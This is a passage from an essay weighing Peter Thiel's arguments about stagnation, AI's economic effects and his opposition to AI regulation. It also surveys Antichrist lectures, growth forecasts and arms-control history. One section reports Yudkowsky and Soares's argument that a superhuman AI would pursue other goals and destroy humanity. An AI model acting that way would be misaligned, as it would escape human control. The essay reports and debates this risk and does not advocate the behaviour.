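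This doubt about AI depends on Thiel's explanation of the slowdown, which blames regulation. If progress slowed mainly because new ideas take more effort to find, AI would be the obvious remedy. At the rate Bloom and colleagues calculated, steady growth requires research effort to increase tenfold over about 43 years. AI that did the work of nine more researchers for every human one would supply that increase all at once. But if regulation is the main obstacle, ten times as many ideas would mostly mean more ideas waiting for approval. Thiel calls his explanation of stagnation the optimistic one, though it gives him less reason to expect much from AI.

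### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

A house-building firm might need 400 hours of desk work, such as design, permits and accounts, and 600 hours of site work for each house, and neither can replace the other. With 100,000 hours of labour a year, it would build 100 houses. If AI did the desk work instantly and the office staff all moved to the site, all 100,000 hours could go to site work and the firm would build about 167 houses. Output would rise by two-thirds, however good the AI became at desk work. If the office staff couldn't do the site work, the firm would still build 100 houses, and any gain would depend on whether they found useful work elsewhere.

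The general rule is:

output multiple = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s/k)

Here s is the share of the work that AI speeds up and k is how many times faster it becomes. Computer scientists know this limit as Amdahl's law, which also applies when only part of a program can run on extra processors. With s at 40 per cent, a tenfold speed-up gives a multiple of 1.56, and even an unlimited speed-up would raise it only to 1.67. Doubling the speed of the site work after that would raise it to 3.33.

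The calculation's weak point is its assumption of fixed proportions. When one kind of work gets cheaper, people use more of it in place of the other. They might choose factory-made houses, which need more design and less site labour. The elasticity of substitution measures the size of this shift. If it is ½, a 1 per cent change in relative prices changes the mix of the two kinds of work by half a per cent. The table shows how much output rises at three elasticities when AI speeds up 40 per cent of the work.

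| Speed-up of the 40 per cent | No substitution (0) | Some (½) | More (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.56 | 1.89 | 2.51 |
| 100 times | 1.66 | 2.44 | 6.31 |
| Instantaneous | 1.67 | 2.78 | no limit |

So the bottleneck argument is only as strong as the evidence that physical work and desk work are hard to substitute for each other. For most things they probably are, since a house still needs a roof however well its construction is scheduled.

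Even with no substitution, a limit of 1.67 would allow a gain equal to fifty years of TFP growth at the pace of the 1994–2004 computer boom. If the change took ten years, it would add about 5 percentage points to annual growth, and even over thirty years it would add 1.7. To justify his estimate of about one point a year, Thiel therefore has to assume not only bottlenecks but also that AI will take over much less than 40 per cent of the work or that the change will be slow.

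### What economists expect

Daron Acemoglu assumed both in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He started from a finding that AI could affect about 20 per cent of the economy's tasks, and an estimate that automating only 23 per cent of those would be worth the cost within ten years. That leaves 4.6 per cent of all tasks. Experiments suggested savings of about 27 per cent of labour costs, or 14.4 per cent of total costs, on each task. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 14.4 per cent gave a TFP gain of 0.66 per cent over the decade, less than a tenth of a percentage point a year.

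The method is sound for small savings, but its inputs are out of date. The experiments tested chatbots from 2022 and 2023, which helped people write letters or answer customers. By late 2026, models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Acemoglu also left out scientific discoveries made with AI, which he didn't expect to matter much within ten years.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, expects more from AI but thinks the gains will arrive slowly. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, he and Christopher Tonetti fitted a model to the history of American automation, in which machines improved much faster than people did and took over one task after another. When automation continues in the model, in research as well as in production, growth speeds up for the next 75 years. But output is only 4 per cent higher by 2040 than it would be without the acceleration,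 and 19 per cent higher by 2060, because people still do some tasks and these tasks, which Jones calls weak links, hold up everything else. The model takes its speed of automation from the past, so it would underestimate the gains if AI took over tasks much faster than earlier machines did.

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated in 2025 that AI would add 1.5 per cent to American output by 2035. Anthropic's estimates, based on how people used its model Claude, were much higher. In November 2025 it studied 100,000 conversations and estimated that AI cut the time people needed for their tasks by about 80 per cent. It calculated that output per hour would grow 1.8 percentage points a year faster if the whole economy adopted such tools over ten years. In January 2026 it lowered this figure to about 1 point after allowing for the tasks at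 which Claude failed. Both figures may be too high for the models of that time, because Anthropic sells Claude and people tend to bring a chatbot the tasks it is good at.

Amodei is far more optimistic than any of these. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he suggested that growth of 10 to 20 per cent a year might be possible.

| Forecast | Gain from AI |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.7% on TFP over ten years |
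| Penn Wharton, 2025 | 1.5% on output by 2035 |
| Jones and Tonetti | 4% on output by 2040 |
| Thiel, June 2025 | 10–16% on output over ten to fifteen years |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | about 10% on output per hour over ten years |
| Amodei, January 2026 | total output 2.6 to 6.2 times as large after ten years |

Thiel's estimate is about fifteen times Acemoglu's, and is sceptical only by the standards of the people who run AI companies. With no substitution, AI could deliver Amodei's numbers only by making between 61 and 84 per cent of all work instantaneous, including a great deal of physical work.

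Official productivity figures can't yet show whether AI is an exception to stagnation. The recovery in American productivity began before ChatGPT existed, and growth over the past year has been close to the average since 2019. If AI's large advances of 2026 have already raised productivity, the rise is too small to stand out. The gains may come later, as they did with electric motors in factories.

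### The case that Thiel underrates AI

Most forecasters have underestimated AI so far. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, did worst. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd himself predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year, and they reached 94 per cent by September. Company leaders, by contrast, were slightly too optimistic.

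This record is a good reason to distrust cautious forecasts of what AI will be able to do. It is much weaker evidence about economic growth, because most of the forecasts concerned tests and sales. Revenue of $100 billion is remarkable for such young companies, but it equals only about 0.3 per cent of American national income, and some of it comes from abroad.

AI's results in mathematics surprised almost everybody. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The solution proves that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his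 unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies this. But Buckmaster and Alpöge also relied heavily on AI. In November they released a proof that the same thing can happen with no outside force. The same month, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

Thiel's comparison with the internet doesn't fit these results well. The internet helped mathematicians find papers and write to one another, but it never proved anything. But neither result makes an aircraft burn less fuel. Engineers had managed without knowing whether the equations could break down, and planners had managed without the linear programming theorem of November 2026.

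There are also signs that progress is still speeding up. In November OpenAI published its models' pretraining loss over time, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calculated from these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Based on the usual relation between computing power and loss, one would expect a slowdown. The figures come from one company and use its own code as the test text, and nobody knows how much a given drop in loss would help in developing better drugs. But they count against the idea that AI, like the internet, made a single jump and then levelled off.

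Amodei has made the fullest argument that intelligence can get past the bottlenecks. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicted that with powerful AI, biology would make 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in five to ten years. He accepts most of the obstacles Thiel raises: cells take time to grow, data can be scarce, some systems are too complex to predict, and people make laws and refuse treatments. He expects AI to find ways around many of these in time, for example by designing experiments that yield more information from fewer trials.

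His best argument is about medicine. He thinks clinical trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work, so it takes thousands of patients to tell a small benefit from chance. A drug with a large effect needs fewer patients and less time, as the Covid-19 vaccines did. If he is right, better science would shorten regulatory delays without any change in the rules, and Thiel's division between hard problems and bad rules would be less sharp than it looks. The argument doesn't apply to preventing a disease that takes ten years to develop, since the trial has to wait for the disease to appear, or to construction projects such as the Second Avenue subway.

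### What has reached the physical world

Weather forecasting is the clearest measured success. Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, according to AFP's November 2026 report *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*. The meteorologist Michael Lowry found that through 6 September of the 2026 season it also beat the official forecasts of storms' paths, by up to 30 per cent at five days. An extra day's warning lets a city evacuate people in better order. But a forecast is information about the physical world, and a better one doesn't improve the buses, roads and shelters or weaken the storm.

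Driverless cars use AI to do physical work, and they have spread slowly. Waymo, a sister company of Google, has engineers who began work on them in 2009. By September 2025 its cars had covered 127 million miles without a driver, about as far as Americans drive in 20 minutes. By the company's own comparison, they had about 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers on the same roads. In each city, Waymo has had to map the streets, test its cars and get permission to carry passengers.

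So far AI's largest effect on the world of atoms is probably the demand it creates. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its earlier trend, according to Fortune's December 2026 article *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Builders are putting up warehouses and power lines with ordinary methods, so the boom raises output while it lasts but doesn't make construction more productive.

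None of this is evidence that AI will stay out of the physical world, since hardly anyone outside the laboratories had used a language model as recently as autumn 2022. But a country takes decades to replace its cars and generations to replace its buildings, while a developer can update a model for every user overnight. Thiel's claim that progress in atoms lags behind progress in bits has held up well through the first years of the AI boom.

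### Maths people and word people

Thiel made one prediction about AI that is specific enough to check. In February 2024 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him, on the podcast Conversations with Tyler, whether people who make a living by writing and playing with ideas would lose their influence. Thiel expected the opposite, saying AI "seems much worse for the math people than the word people". Others had told him that within three to five years AI would solve all the problems in the US Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students.

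He tied this to a complaint that modern societies, and Silicon Valley most of all, use mathematical ability as a test for everything. Medical schools use physics and calculus to weed out applicants, though he doubts that either has much to do with a surgeon's dexterity. As a young man he was a strong chess player and thought chess was a good general test of ability, until a computer beat the world champion in 1997. He expected mathematics to lose its standing as a test in the same way, and thought the change was overdue.

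Fortune's *Peter Thiel previously warned AI is a bigger threat to tech roles* (2026) summarised this as a bigger threat to technical roles than to creative thinkers. That is a different claim, because many technical jobs need little mathematics and much paid writing, such as product descriptions, isn't very creative.

Thiel was right about what AI can do, and the people he was quoting were too cautious. In July 2025, seventeen months after the interview, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. A year later, models were settling questions that professional mathematicians had failed to answer for decades.

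Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three researchers at MIT, surveyed 268 mathematics graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, published in October 2026. About 70 per cent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all respondents answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds more results. The survey measures only what people expect, and worried people may have been more likely to reply. It also has no comparison group of young historians or novelists, so it can't show that maths people are worse off.

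Data on jobs mostly point the other way. Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu studied a large online market for freelancers, comparing jobs that ChatGPT could do with manual jobs. In the eight months after ChatGPT's release, advertisements for writing fell by about 30 per cent relative to those for manual jobs, and advertisements for software and web development by about 21 per cent. After image generators appeared, advertisements for graphic design fell by about 17 per cent. Freelance work is easy to cancel, so these markets react before ordinary employment does. The study also ended in 2023, when models wrote much better than they programmed.

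Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen have since found, using payroll records covering millions of American workers, that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20 per cent by July 2025 from its peak in late 2022, while older developers kept their jobs. Employment also fell among young customer service staff, whose work is almost all words. Higher interest rates and earlier overhiring at technology companies may explain part of the fall among developers.

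Goldman's figures, which run to October 2026, don't separate the two groups either. Goldman sees AI weighing on jobs in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. By then, companies had blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs since May 2023, or about 5,000 a month. US employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in a typical month. Some companies may have blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

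Thiel was right that machines would become more impressive at maths than at writing, but the word people lost work first, and it isn't clear that the maths people have since lost more. Employers cut jobs where a machine's output is good enough, even if the skill isn't its most impressive, and machines could write adequate product descriptions early on.

His chess comparison is also less gloomy than he made it sound. More people play chess now than before 1997, and the best players earn a good living from tournaments, teaching and online broadcasts because spectators want to watch people play, even though any phone plays better. Mathematicians who teach may be in a similar position, but those whose employers want only the answer are not.

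## From fear of central power to opposing AI regulation

Thiel told The Spectator in December 2025 that AI is the only large source of growth left. If he is right, slowing it down would hurt the economy. He also thinks that attempts to control AI lead towards a world government. He now uses his claims about stagnation and central power to argue against regulating a technology he once called communist.

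### The argument in steps

Thiel has not set out the whole argument in one place, but his book, essays and interviews contain each step:

1. Nuclear war, climate change and AI threaten every country, so frightened people ask for controls that cover the whole world.
2. Only a single world government could enforce such controls.
3. A world government would become totalitarian, because it would have no rivals and nobody could move away from it.
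4. It would also freeze technology, since new inventions are what it promises to protect people from.
5. A society without growth turns on itself, because one group can gain only what another loses.
6. AI is the only large source of growth left.
7. Regulating AI is therefore more dangerous than letting it develop.

Thiel gave the fullest version of the opening steps to Ross Douthat in June 2025. He said that people's default answer to every existential risk is one-world governance, which for AI would mean an authority that logs every keystroke so that nobody can program a dangerous machine. The step about conflict appeared earlier, in *Zero to One* (2014), where he and Blake Masters wrote that without new technology "stagnation is likely to erupt into conflict", and that a global conflict could end in extinction.

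The step from stagnation to conflict is plausible but far from certain. Japan's economy has grown by less than 1 per cent a year on average since the early 1990s, yet the country has stayed peaceful and democratic.

The conclusion is also broader than the argument supports. Most AI rules are national, and a law that makes a company test its models before selling them in one country falls far short of world government. Thiel answered in the same interview that national regulators can govern the world by default. He said that other countries defer to the FDA on medicines, and that nobody would trust Argentine regulators to approve a new type of reactor. But countries choose to defer, and some don't. China runs more than fifty reactors under its own licensing system, and Russia approved a Covid-19 vaccine in August 2020 without waiting for foreign regulators.

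Thiel and the people he attacks are weighing the same two dangers, since existential risk is usually defined to include permanent tyranny as well as extinction. Suppose unregulated AI carried a 5 per cent chance of extinction and a 1 per cent chance of permanent tyranny. If worldwide rules changed these to 3 and 2 per cent, the total would fall from 6 to 5 per cent, and the rules would be worth having. If the rules cut the chance of extinction to 3 per cent but raised the chance of tyranny to 4, the total would rise to 7 per cent, and Thiel would be right. He gives no estimate of either danger, so his conclusion depends on a comparison he hasn't made.

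### The religious version

In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a ruler who deceives and briefly dominates the world before Christ returns. St Paul warned the Thessalonians that destruction would come while people were saying "peace and safety", which Thiel treats as the Antichrist's slogan. In *Voyages to the End of the World* (First Things, 2025), he and Sam Wolfe follow the figure through four works of fiction. In the oldest, Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* (1626), a secretive research institute runs a rich island and decides which of its inventions to publish. Thiel and Wolfe think the island's hidden ruler is an Antichrist who will conquer the world with submarines and aircraft. In Alan Moore's 1980s comic *Watchmen*, a billionaire stages a fake alien invasion that kills millions and frightens the Americans and the Soviets into forming a world government. Thiel and Wolfe conclude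 that since the atomic bomb, the way to win power has been to scare people about the future. They recast the choice offered by a 1946 propaganda film, one world or none, as "Antichrist or Armageddon?" and want Christians to refuse both and pray for new technologies.

Their second essay, First Things' *The Pope and the Antichrist* (July 2026), is mainly about Pope Benedict XVI, who they think believed he was living in the end times. They think he suspected Hans Küng, a liberal theologian who sought world peace through dialogue between religions. They compare Küng with the Antichrist in a story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, where the Antichrist is a humanitarian who writes a best-seller about universal peace and prosperity. The essay has less to do with AI than reports suggested. It mentions AI once, in a list of dangers that young people fear, and doesn't discuss regulating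 it. Lichtenberg described its Antichrist as a technocrat with climate activists and AI safety researchers as his "legionnaires", but the essay uses neither "technocrat" nor "legionnaires". "Legionnaires" comes from recordings of the 2025 San Francisco lectures. According to Particle.news' *Leaked Recordings Show Peter Thiel Cast AI Critics and Greta Thunberg*, Thiel said in those lectures that the modern Antichrist is "someone like Greta or Eliezer". He meant Greta Thunberg, the climate campaigner, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who wants a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI.

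Benedict is an awkward ally for Thiel, who fears world government. In his 2009 encyclical *Caritas in Veritate*, Benedict called for "a true world political authority", bound by law, to manage the global economy, disarmament and migration. Thiel and Wolfe quote another of his encyclicals but don't mention this one.

Joe Lonsdale, who founded Palantir with Thiel, defends the religious language as a way to think about new dangers. He says in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* that a reader can find the model useful without believing in a beast with ten horns, or even that the Antichrist is one person. Paul wrote of a restrainer, in Greek the *katechon*, that holds the Antichrist back. Lonsdale notes, as critics tend not to, that Thiel thinks the United States may play this part but could itself become the Antichrist if it turned into a uniform world order. So the theory is at least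 not simple praise of America. Lonsdale also argues for an open mind because Thiel backed Facebook and Donald Trump early, though that record is not evidence about the end of the world. Sam Havelock, a former Navy SEAL, replied under the essay that Thiel had shared these ideas with invited audiences and not with theologians who could challenge them.

### Rome, Aspen, Berlin and Nashville

In March 2026 Thiel gave four invitation-only lectures on the Antichrist in Rome, close to the Vatican. The Catholic universities first linked to the lectures denied any official role, according to the National Catholic Reporter. No full public record exists, so the July essay, which he says draws on the lectures, is the best guide to their contents.

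On 30 June Thiel spoke at the Aspen Ideas Festival in Colorado with the political scientist Francis Fukuyama. The organisers did not record the panel but let reporters take notes, according to the CNN report quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *JD Vance's puppet master having a very normal one* (2026). Short quotations from the panel are probably accurate, but nobody outside the room can check their context.

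The headline of CNN's report, *Peter Thiel in Aspen* (Walters, 2026), quotes Thiel as saying that Pope Leo XIV is "working for the Chinese Communists". He was describing the effect of the pope's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, not alleging a plot. The encyclical, published in May, called for stronger international oversight of AI. Thiel argued, to laughter from the audience, that it would slow only the American side of the race, because Americans might take notice of it and China's leaders wouldn't.

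CNN Chile's *Peter Thiel acusa al Papa León XIV* (2026), a Spanish version of the same report, reports that Thiel called the European Union "the rule of law" and "a bad AI". He described a bureaucratic system that turns citizens into non-player characters, the computer-controlled background figures in a video game. In 2018 Reid Hoffman had praised AI by calling it the rule of law. Thiel now makes the same comparison as an insult, so he seems to object to any system that governs people by impersonal rules, with or without computers. He also defended a strong American presidency against what he called the tyrannical government of lawyers.

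Thiel accused Anthropic, without giving evidence, of planning to rig the 2028 election for the Democrats. Anthropic responded by pointing to a blog post about election integrity and political bias. *Peter Thiel called the pope a communist*, from the personal newsletter developia, adds that he called Anthropic "a woke liberal company" that is winning the AI race. The accusation is at odds with his opposition to regulation, because if an AI company could steal a national election, voters would have a strong reason to want outsiders to inspect its models.

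The Berlin remarks are the easiest to check, because Axel Springer published the interview as a podcast on 24 September. As Constantin quotes him, Thiel told Mathias Döpfner that he was not calling Pope Leo an agent of the communists, but that Leo had acted as a "useful idiot" for the Party. Thiel made the same argument here as at Aspen, but more mildly and more clearly.

Four days later he began a series of four Monday evening lectures at the Grand Lodge of Tennessee in Nashville. Motycka, in *Thiel’s 'Antichrist' Never Turns Up*, reported for the Nashville Scene that the Antichrist never appeared in about six hours of political, economic and religious history. Politico obtained recordings of the first two evenings. Tuddenham reports that in them Thiel said Barack Obama and the pope had both taken up AI because it was unpopular and the issue would make them more popular. He said the pope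 needed a distraction from the Church's child abuse scandals. This is a guess about motives, and the dates count against it. The Vatican began asking technology companies to sign a statement on AI ethics in 2020, long before most voters had an opinion on the subject. Two days after his election in May 2025, Leo named AI as one reason for choosing his papal name.

*Peter Thiel Warns That a Future Democratic President* (Uniting Now, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, reports that Thiel warned in Nashville of a future Democratic president who would use technology regulation to impose a one-world government. If accurate, this would be his most direct link between AI rules and the Antichrist, but the claim needs a better source.

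### A donor who changed sides

Thiel once funded the kind of research he now attacks. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 and came to believe that machines smarter than people would be dangerous unless someone first worked out how to give them safe goals. Thiel put up $100,000 in matching funds in 2006 and gave more than $1 million over the following years. DeepMind's founders met him through one of the institute's conferences in 2010, and he became an early investor in their company. The institute changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

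MIRI's researchers grew much gloomier. On April Fools' Day 2022, Yudkowsky published a mostly serious post saying that MIRI's new strategy was to help humanity "die with dignity". In a speech at the Oxford Union in January 2023, Thiel cited the post as an example of how people once excited about the future had come to want technology stopped. In the Nashville recordings he said that effective altruism, the movement that funds and staffs much AI safety research, had "brainwashed" many of the people working on AI.

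The institute's main fear had not changed since Thiel became a donor. By 2006 Yudkowsky already thought that careless work on AI could kill everyone. Afterwards the staff lost confidence that anyone would solve the problem in time, so they went from wanting AI sooner to not wanting it at all. Thiel could work with people who feared AI while they were trying to build it safely, but he broke with them when they wanted everyone to stop.

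### In 2018 the danger was AI itself

In 2018 Thiel warned that AI puts control in few hands, but by 2026 he was warning about the people who want to restrain it. He has not explained how the two warnings fit together, but there are ways to reconcile them.

The most convincing argument is that a world government would be a worse concentration of power than anything AI has produced. While power is split among several companies and countries, an engineer can join a rival firm, a customer can download an open-weight model and a dissident can sometimes emigrate. A worldwide regulator with the powers Thiel describes would remove all these choices. In 2019 he defended American technology companies for the same reason, saying they were less centralised than the Chinese alternative.

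Regulation can also concentrate an industry. If a company needs a licence and a large compliance department before it may train a model, Google will manage but a small laboratory may not. Founders Fund's investment in Sentient, the open-source AI company, fits this view. The argument is strongest against rules that impose the same fixed cost on every developer, and weak against rules that apply only to the largest models, whose developers already spend billions.

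His fears about money have changed less than his view of AI. The Christian Post's *4 highlights from Peter Thiel’s leaked ‘Antichrist’ lectures* (2026) describes an Antichrist who abolishes financial freedom. According to Particle.news, Thiel said in San Francisco that tax treaties, sanctions and payment controls could combine into a system that strips people of financial privacy. He had this danger in mind when he called crypto libertarian.

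But someone who still believed that AI favours central control would want domestic safeguards against it. Courts could limit the use of face recognition, or outsiders could check models for hidden loyalties to their makers, as Tom Davidson and colleagues recommend. Neither needs a world government. Thiel offers competition and crypto, which do little for a person whose own government is watching them, and at Aspen he wanted a stronger president and weaker lawyers. Chua-Eoan (2026), in *Peter Thiel's Antichrist Tour Steps onto the Pope's Turf*, finds the same paradox in the Rome lectures, where Thiel feared a global empire but also wanted a technological system to restrain evil.

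The other way to reconcile fear of central power with opposition to AI regulation is to point to rivalry with China. If America slows down and China doesn't, the more centralised country gains the more powerful technology. Thiel already made this complaint against Google in 2019, so he didn't invent it to answer the pope. The argument depends on China refusing to join in limiting AI. Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel's antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race* points out that Xi Jinping also calls for global governance of AI. In 2025 China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, based in Shanghai. The proposal may be a bid for influence over the rules, but nobody can find out without negotiating whether China would accept limits.

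China also regulates its developers, for example by requiring chatbots to pass political tests, but those tests concern speech and don't stop a company from training a stronger model. Thiel is right that limiting the capability of only American companies' models would help Chinese companies. The best Chinese models were about three months behind in December 2026, so American companies could lose their lead if they alone paused for half a year.

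### Does his money explain the change?

Critics have a simpler explanation, which is self-interest. Lichtenberg thinks Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel. He also thinks that calling them servants of the Antichrist ends the debate, because nobody can discuss the details of a rule with an opponent who considers it demonic. Diehl, in *Deconstructing the Worldview of Peter Thiel*, suspects that some of Thiel's beliefs are sophistry, since most people's ideologies match their interests. Smiley (2026), in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, written for Baptist News Global after the Nashville lectures, says that Thiel fits the part better than his suspects do, because he has the wealth, influence and technology to help a state watch its citizens.

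Thiel has financial interests in AI, but they don't explain the timing of his statements. He had a large stake in Palantir when he called AI communist, which was poor advertising for a company that sells data analysis to governments. His investments don't closely match his speeches either. His hedge fund sold all its shares in the chip company Nvidia in the third quarter of 2025. In February 2026 Founders Fund helped to lead a $30 billion investment in Anthropic, less than five months before he accused the company of planning to rig an election.

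A change in the public debate explains more of this shift than Thiel's financial interests do. In 2018 few politicians were proposing limits on AI, so he had little to oppose. He was already hostile to regulators in other fields, as his 2011 complaints about the FDA and environmentalists show. When people began to want AI regulated, he opposed that too. His interests may still affect how hard he looks for objections to his own view, because he would lose money under some of the rules he condemns.

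Lichtenberg's objection about closing the debate applies even if Thiel is sincere. It applies more strongly to the lectures than to the Berlin interview, where Thiel's argument about China is an ordinary claim that anyone can test.

### Limiting weapons without a world government

Decades of history count against the claim that worldwide rules require a world government. In *Voyages to the End of the World*, Thiel and Wolfe cite a speech President Kennedy gave in June 1963 as a revival of the "one world" project. Kennedy did speak of a system for settling disputes and abolishing arms. But he also announced talks with Moscow on nuclear tests, and eight weeks later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning tests in the air, in space and under water. The three governments remained separate, and the United States and the Soviet Union remained enemies.

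Other treaties have done more. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and nine have them today. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit reactors and count nuclear material in countries that have promised not to build bombs, but the agency can't arrest anyone or change a government. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000.

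Treaties without a world government are also easier to break. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then ran a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The last treaty capping American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. This record will not satisfy someone who thinks a single violation could end the world, and Thiel's argument is strongest against people who believe this about AI.

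In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that nobody knows how to control what a much cleverer machine would want. They think such a machine would probably destroy humanity in pursuit of something else, whichever country built it. If they are right, Thiel's argument about China fails, because nobody wins a race to build one. They want countries to agree to stop trying, supervise powerful chips, and enforce the agreement on countries that refuse. In a 2023 article for *Time*, Yudkowsky said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre from the air. This alliance of states would not be a world government, but it would have to watch the whole world and threaten war, so Thiel's fear of where it could lead is reasonable.

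Nick Bostrom comes closest to the view that Thiel attributes to his opponents. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been useful, but one might be a technology that destroys any civilisation that discovers it. He imagines physicists discovering that anyone could make an atomic explosion from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to use it, there would be about 8,000 such people today. Bostrom argues that only very thorough policing and effective global governance could prevent disaster in such a world. Thiel read these conditions out at the Oxford Union as proof of what the safety movement wants. But Bostrom does not claim that such a technology exists, and he warns that the surveillance and the global authority could lead to tyranny.

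So the dispute depends partly on how much computing power dangerous AI will need. Training one of the strongest models takes tens of thousands of chips, and Epoch AI was able to estimate the size of Huawei's largest site from satellite photographs of its cooling equipment. A treaty that limited only such sites would need inspectors and photographs, as nuclear treaties do, but it would not need to monitor anyone's keystrokes. Better methods may eventually let a small firm train an equally capable model on a few hundred chips. Inspectors would then have to look in many more places, and the treaty would begin to resemble what Thiel fears. Developers already cannot recall copies of open-weight models.

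### Would the tyrant use AI?

Douthat's most difficult question for Thiel was whether he might be hastening the central power he fears. Twentieth-century totalitarian states failed partly because they couldn't know what was going on, Douthat said, so a ruler who promised peace and safety would need AI, or something like it, to govern the world. He added that such a ruler might stop further progress but be very pleased with what Palantir had already made.

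Thiel replied that he obviously didn't think he was doing that. He then asked whether it was so preposterous to say that the world had submitted to "peace and safetyism" for fifty years. This doesn't answer Douthat, who had asked about the tools a future tyrant would use, not the cause of stagnation.

The first essay contains a better answer than Thiel gave. Its last example is *One Piece*, a Japanese comic in which a World Government has ruled the oceans for eight centuries. The government suppresses old technologies and orders the death of a scientist who reveals them, but it uses a weapon like a nuclear bomb itself. A real regulator could likewise forbid the public to have powerful AI while keeping it for the police. Thiel could then hold both that AI is a tool of central control and that AI regulation is dangerous, because the regulator would keep the tool.

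That answer supports only some of his politics. It is a good reason to oppose rules that exempt armies and intelligence agencies, and to want regulators who answer to courts and elected parliaments. But limits on what governments themselves may do with AI would make things harder for a future tyrant, so it doesn't justify opposing them. Kulveit and colleagues' fear that governments will stop needing their citizens' work is also a reason for some regulation, because ordinary competition would bring this about if nobody made any rules.

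### The replies from Rome

Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, published the best-known Catholic reply during the Rome lectures. Its title asked, rhetorically, whether Thiel should be burned at the stake, and The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel’s Antichrist Circus Smacked Down in Rome* gives the English title as "American Heresy". The heresy Benanti meant was political. In the July essay, Thiel mentions the reply without naming Benanti, describing it as a priest's accusation of heresy "against the liberal consensus". ReligiousLiberty.TV (2026) reports that Benanti called Thiel a "political theologian", someone who uses religious ideas to justify a political order.

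Benanti mainly criticizes the world described in *The Sovereign Individual*, a book for which Thiel wrote the preface. He describes a clever elite that lives beyond the reach of any country's laws and leaves behind a mass of people it no longer needs, which ends democracy. Thiel instead fears a government that nobody can escape. Both could happen, and rules that only national governments enforce do little about the elite Benanti fears, because the rich can move.

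The Jesuit Antonio Spadaro, who now works in the Vatican's department for culture, had already criticised this style of politics in a 2017 article with Marcelo Figueroa. He objected to American Christians who divide the world into absolute good and absolute evil and treat political opponents as enemies in an apocalyptic battle. Massimo Faggioli, a church historian, made a similar complaint after Aspen. He told the National Catholic Reporter that Thiel's remark about the pope showed a war mentality, in which anyone not helping one side must be working for the other.

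David Gibson, of Fordham University, suggested to the same paper that Thiel was really offended because China was ahead in the AI race. Judging by models and computing power, America is ahead, so this reply fails. Faggioli's reply is stronger because it doesn't depend on who is winning. The pope could be wrong about what would slow China and still be right that AI needs limits.

Thiel and Wolfe escape their own dilemma by refusing both the Antichrist and Armageddon and praying for new technologies. In *Corrupting the Katechon*, the theologian Farrow objects to this, commenting drily that the "tech bro" turns out to be the one who can help restrain the Antichrist, provided people leave him alone. New technology may well help against some dangers, as vaccines do. But a prayer for new inventions gives no guidance on which ones to build first or what to do if one of them is the danger.

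### The companies ask to slow down

In September 2026, according to Tuddenham, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly backed Dario Amodei's call to slow the growth of AI's abilities. All three build AI, and none fits Thiel's picture of an opponent of technology. Musk was also Thiel's colleague at PayPal.

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limits as safety improves. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. They said they would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, than give up human control, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggested basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts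 text.

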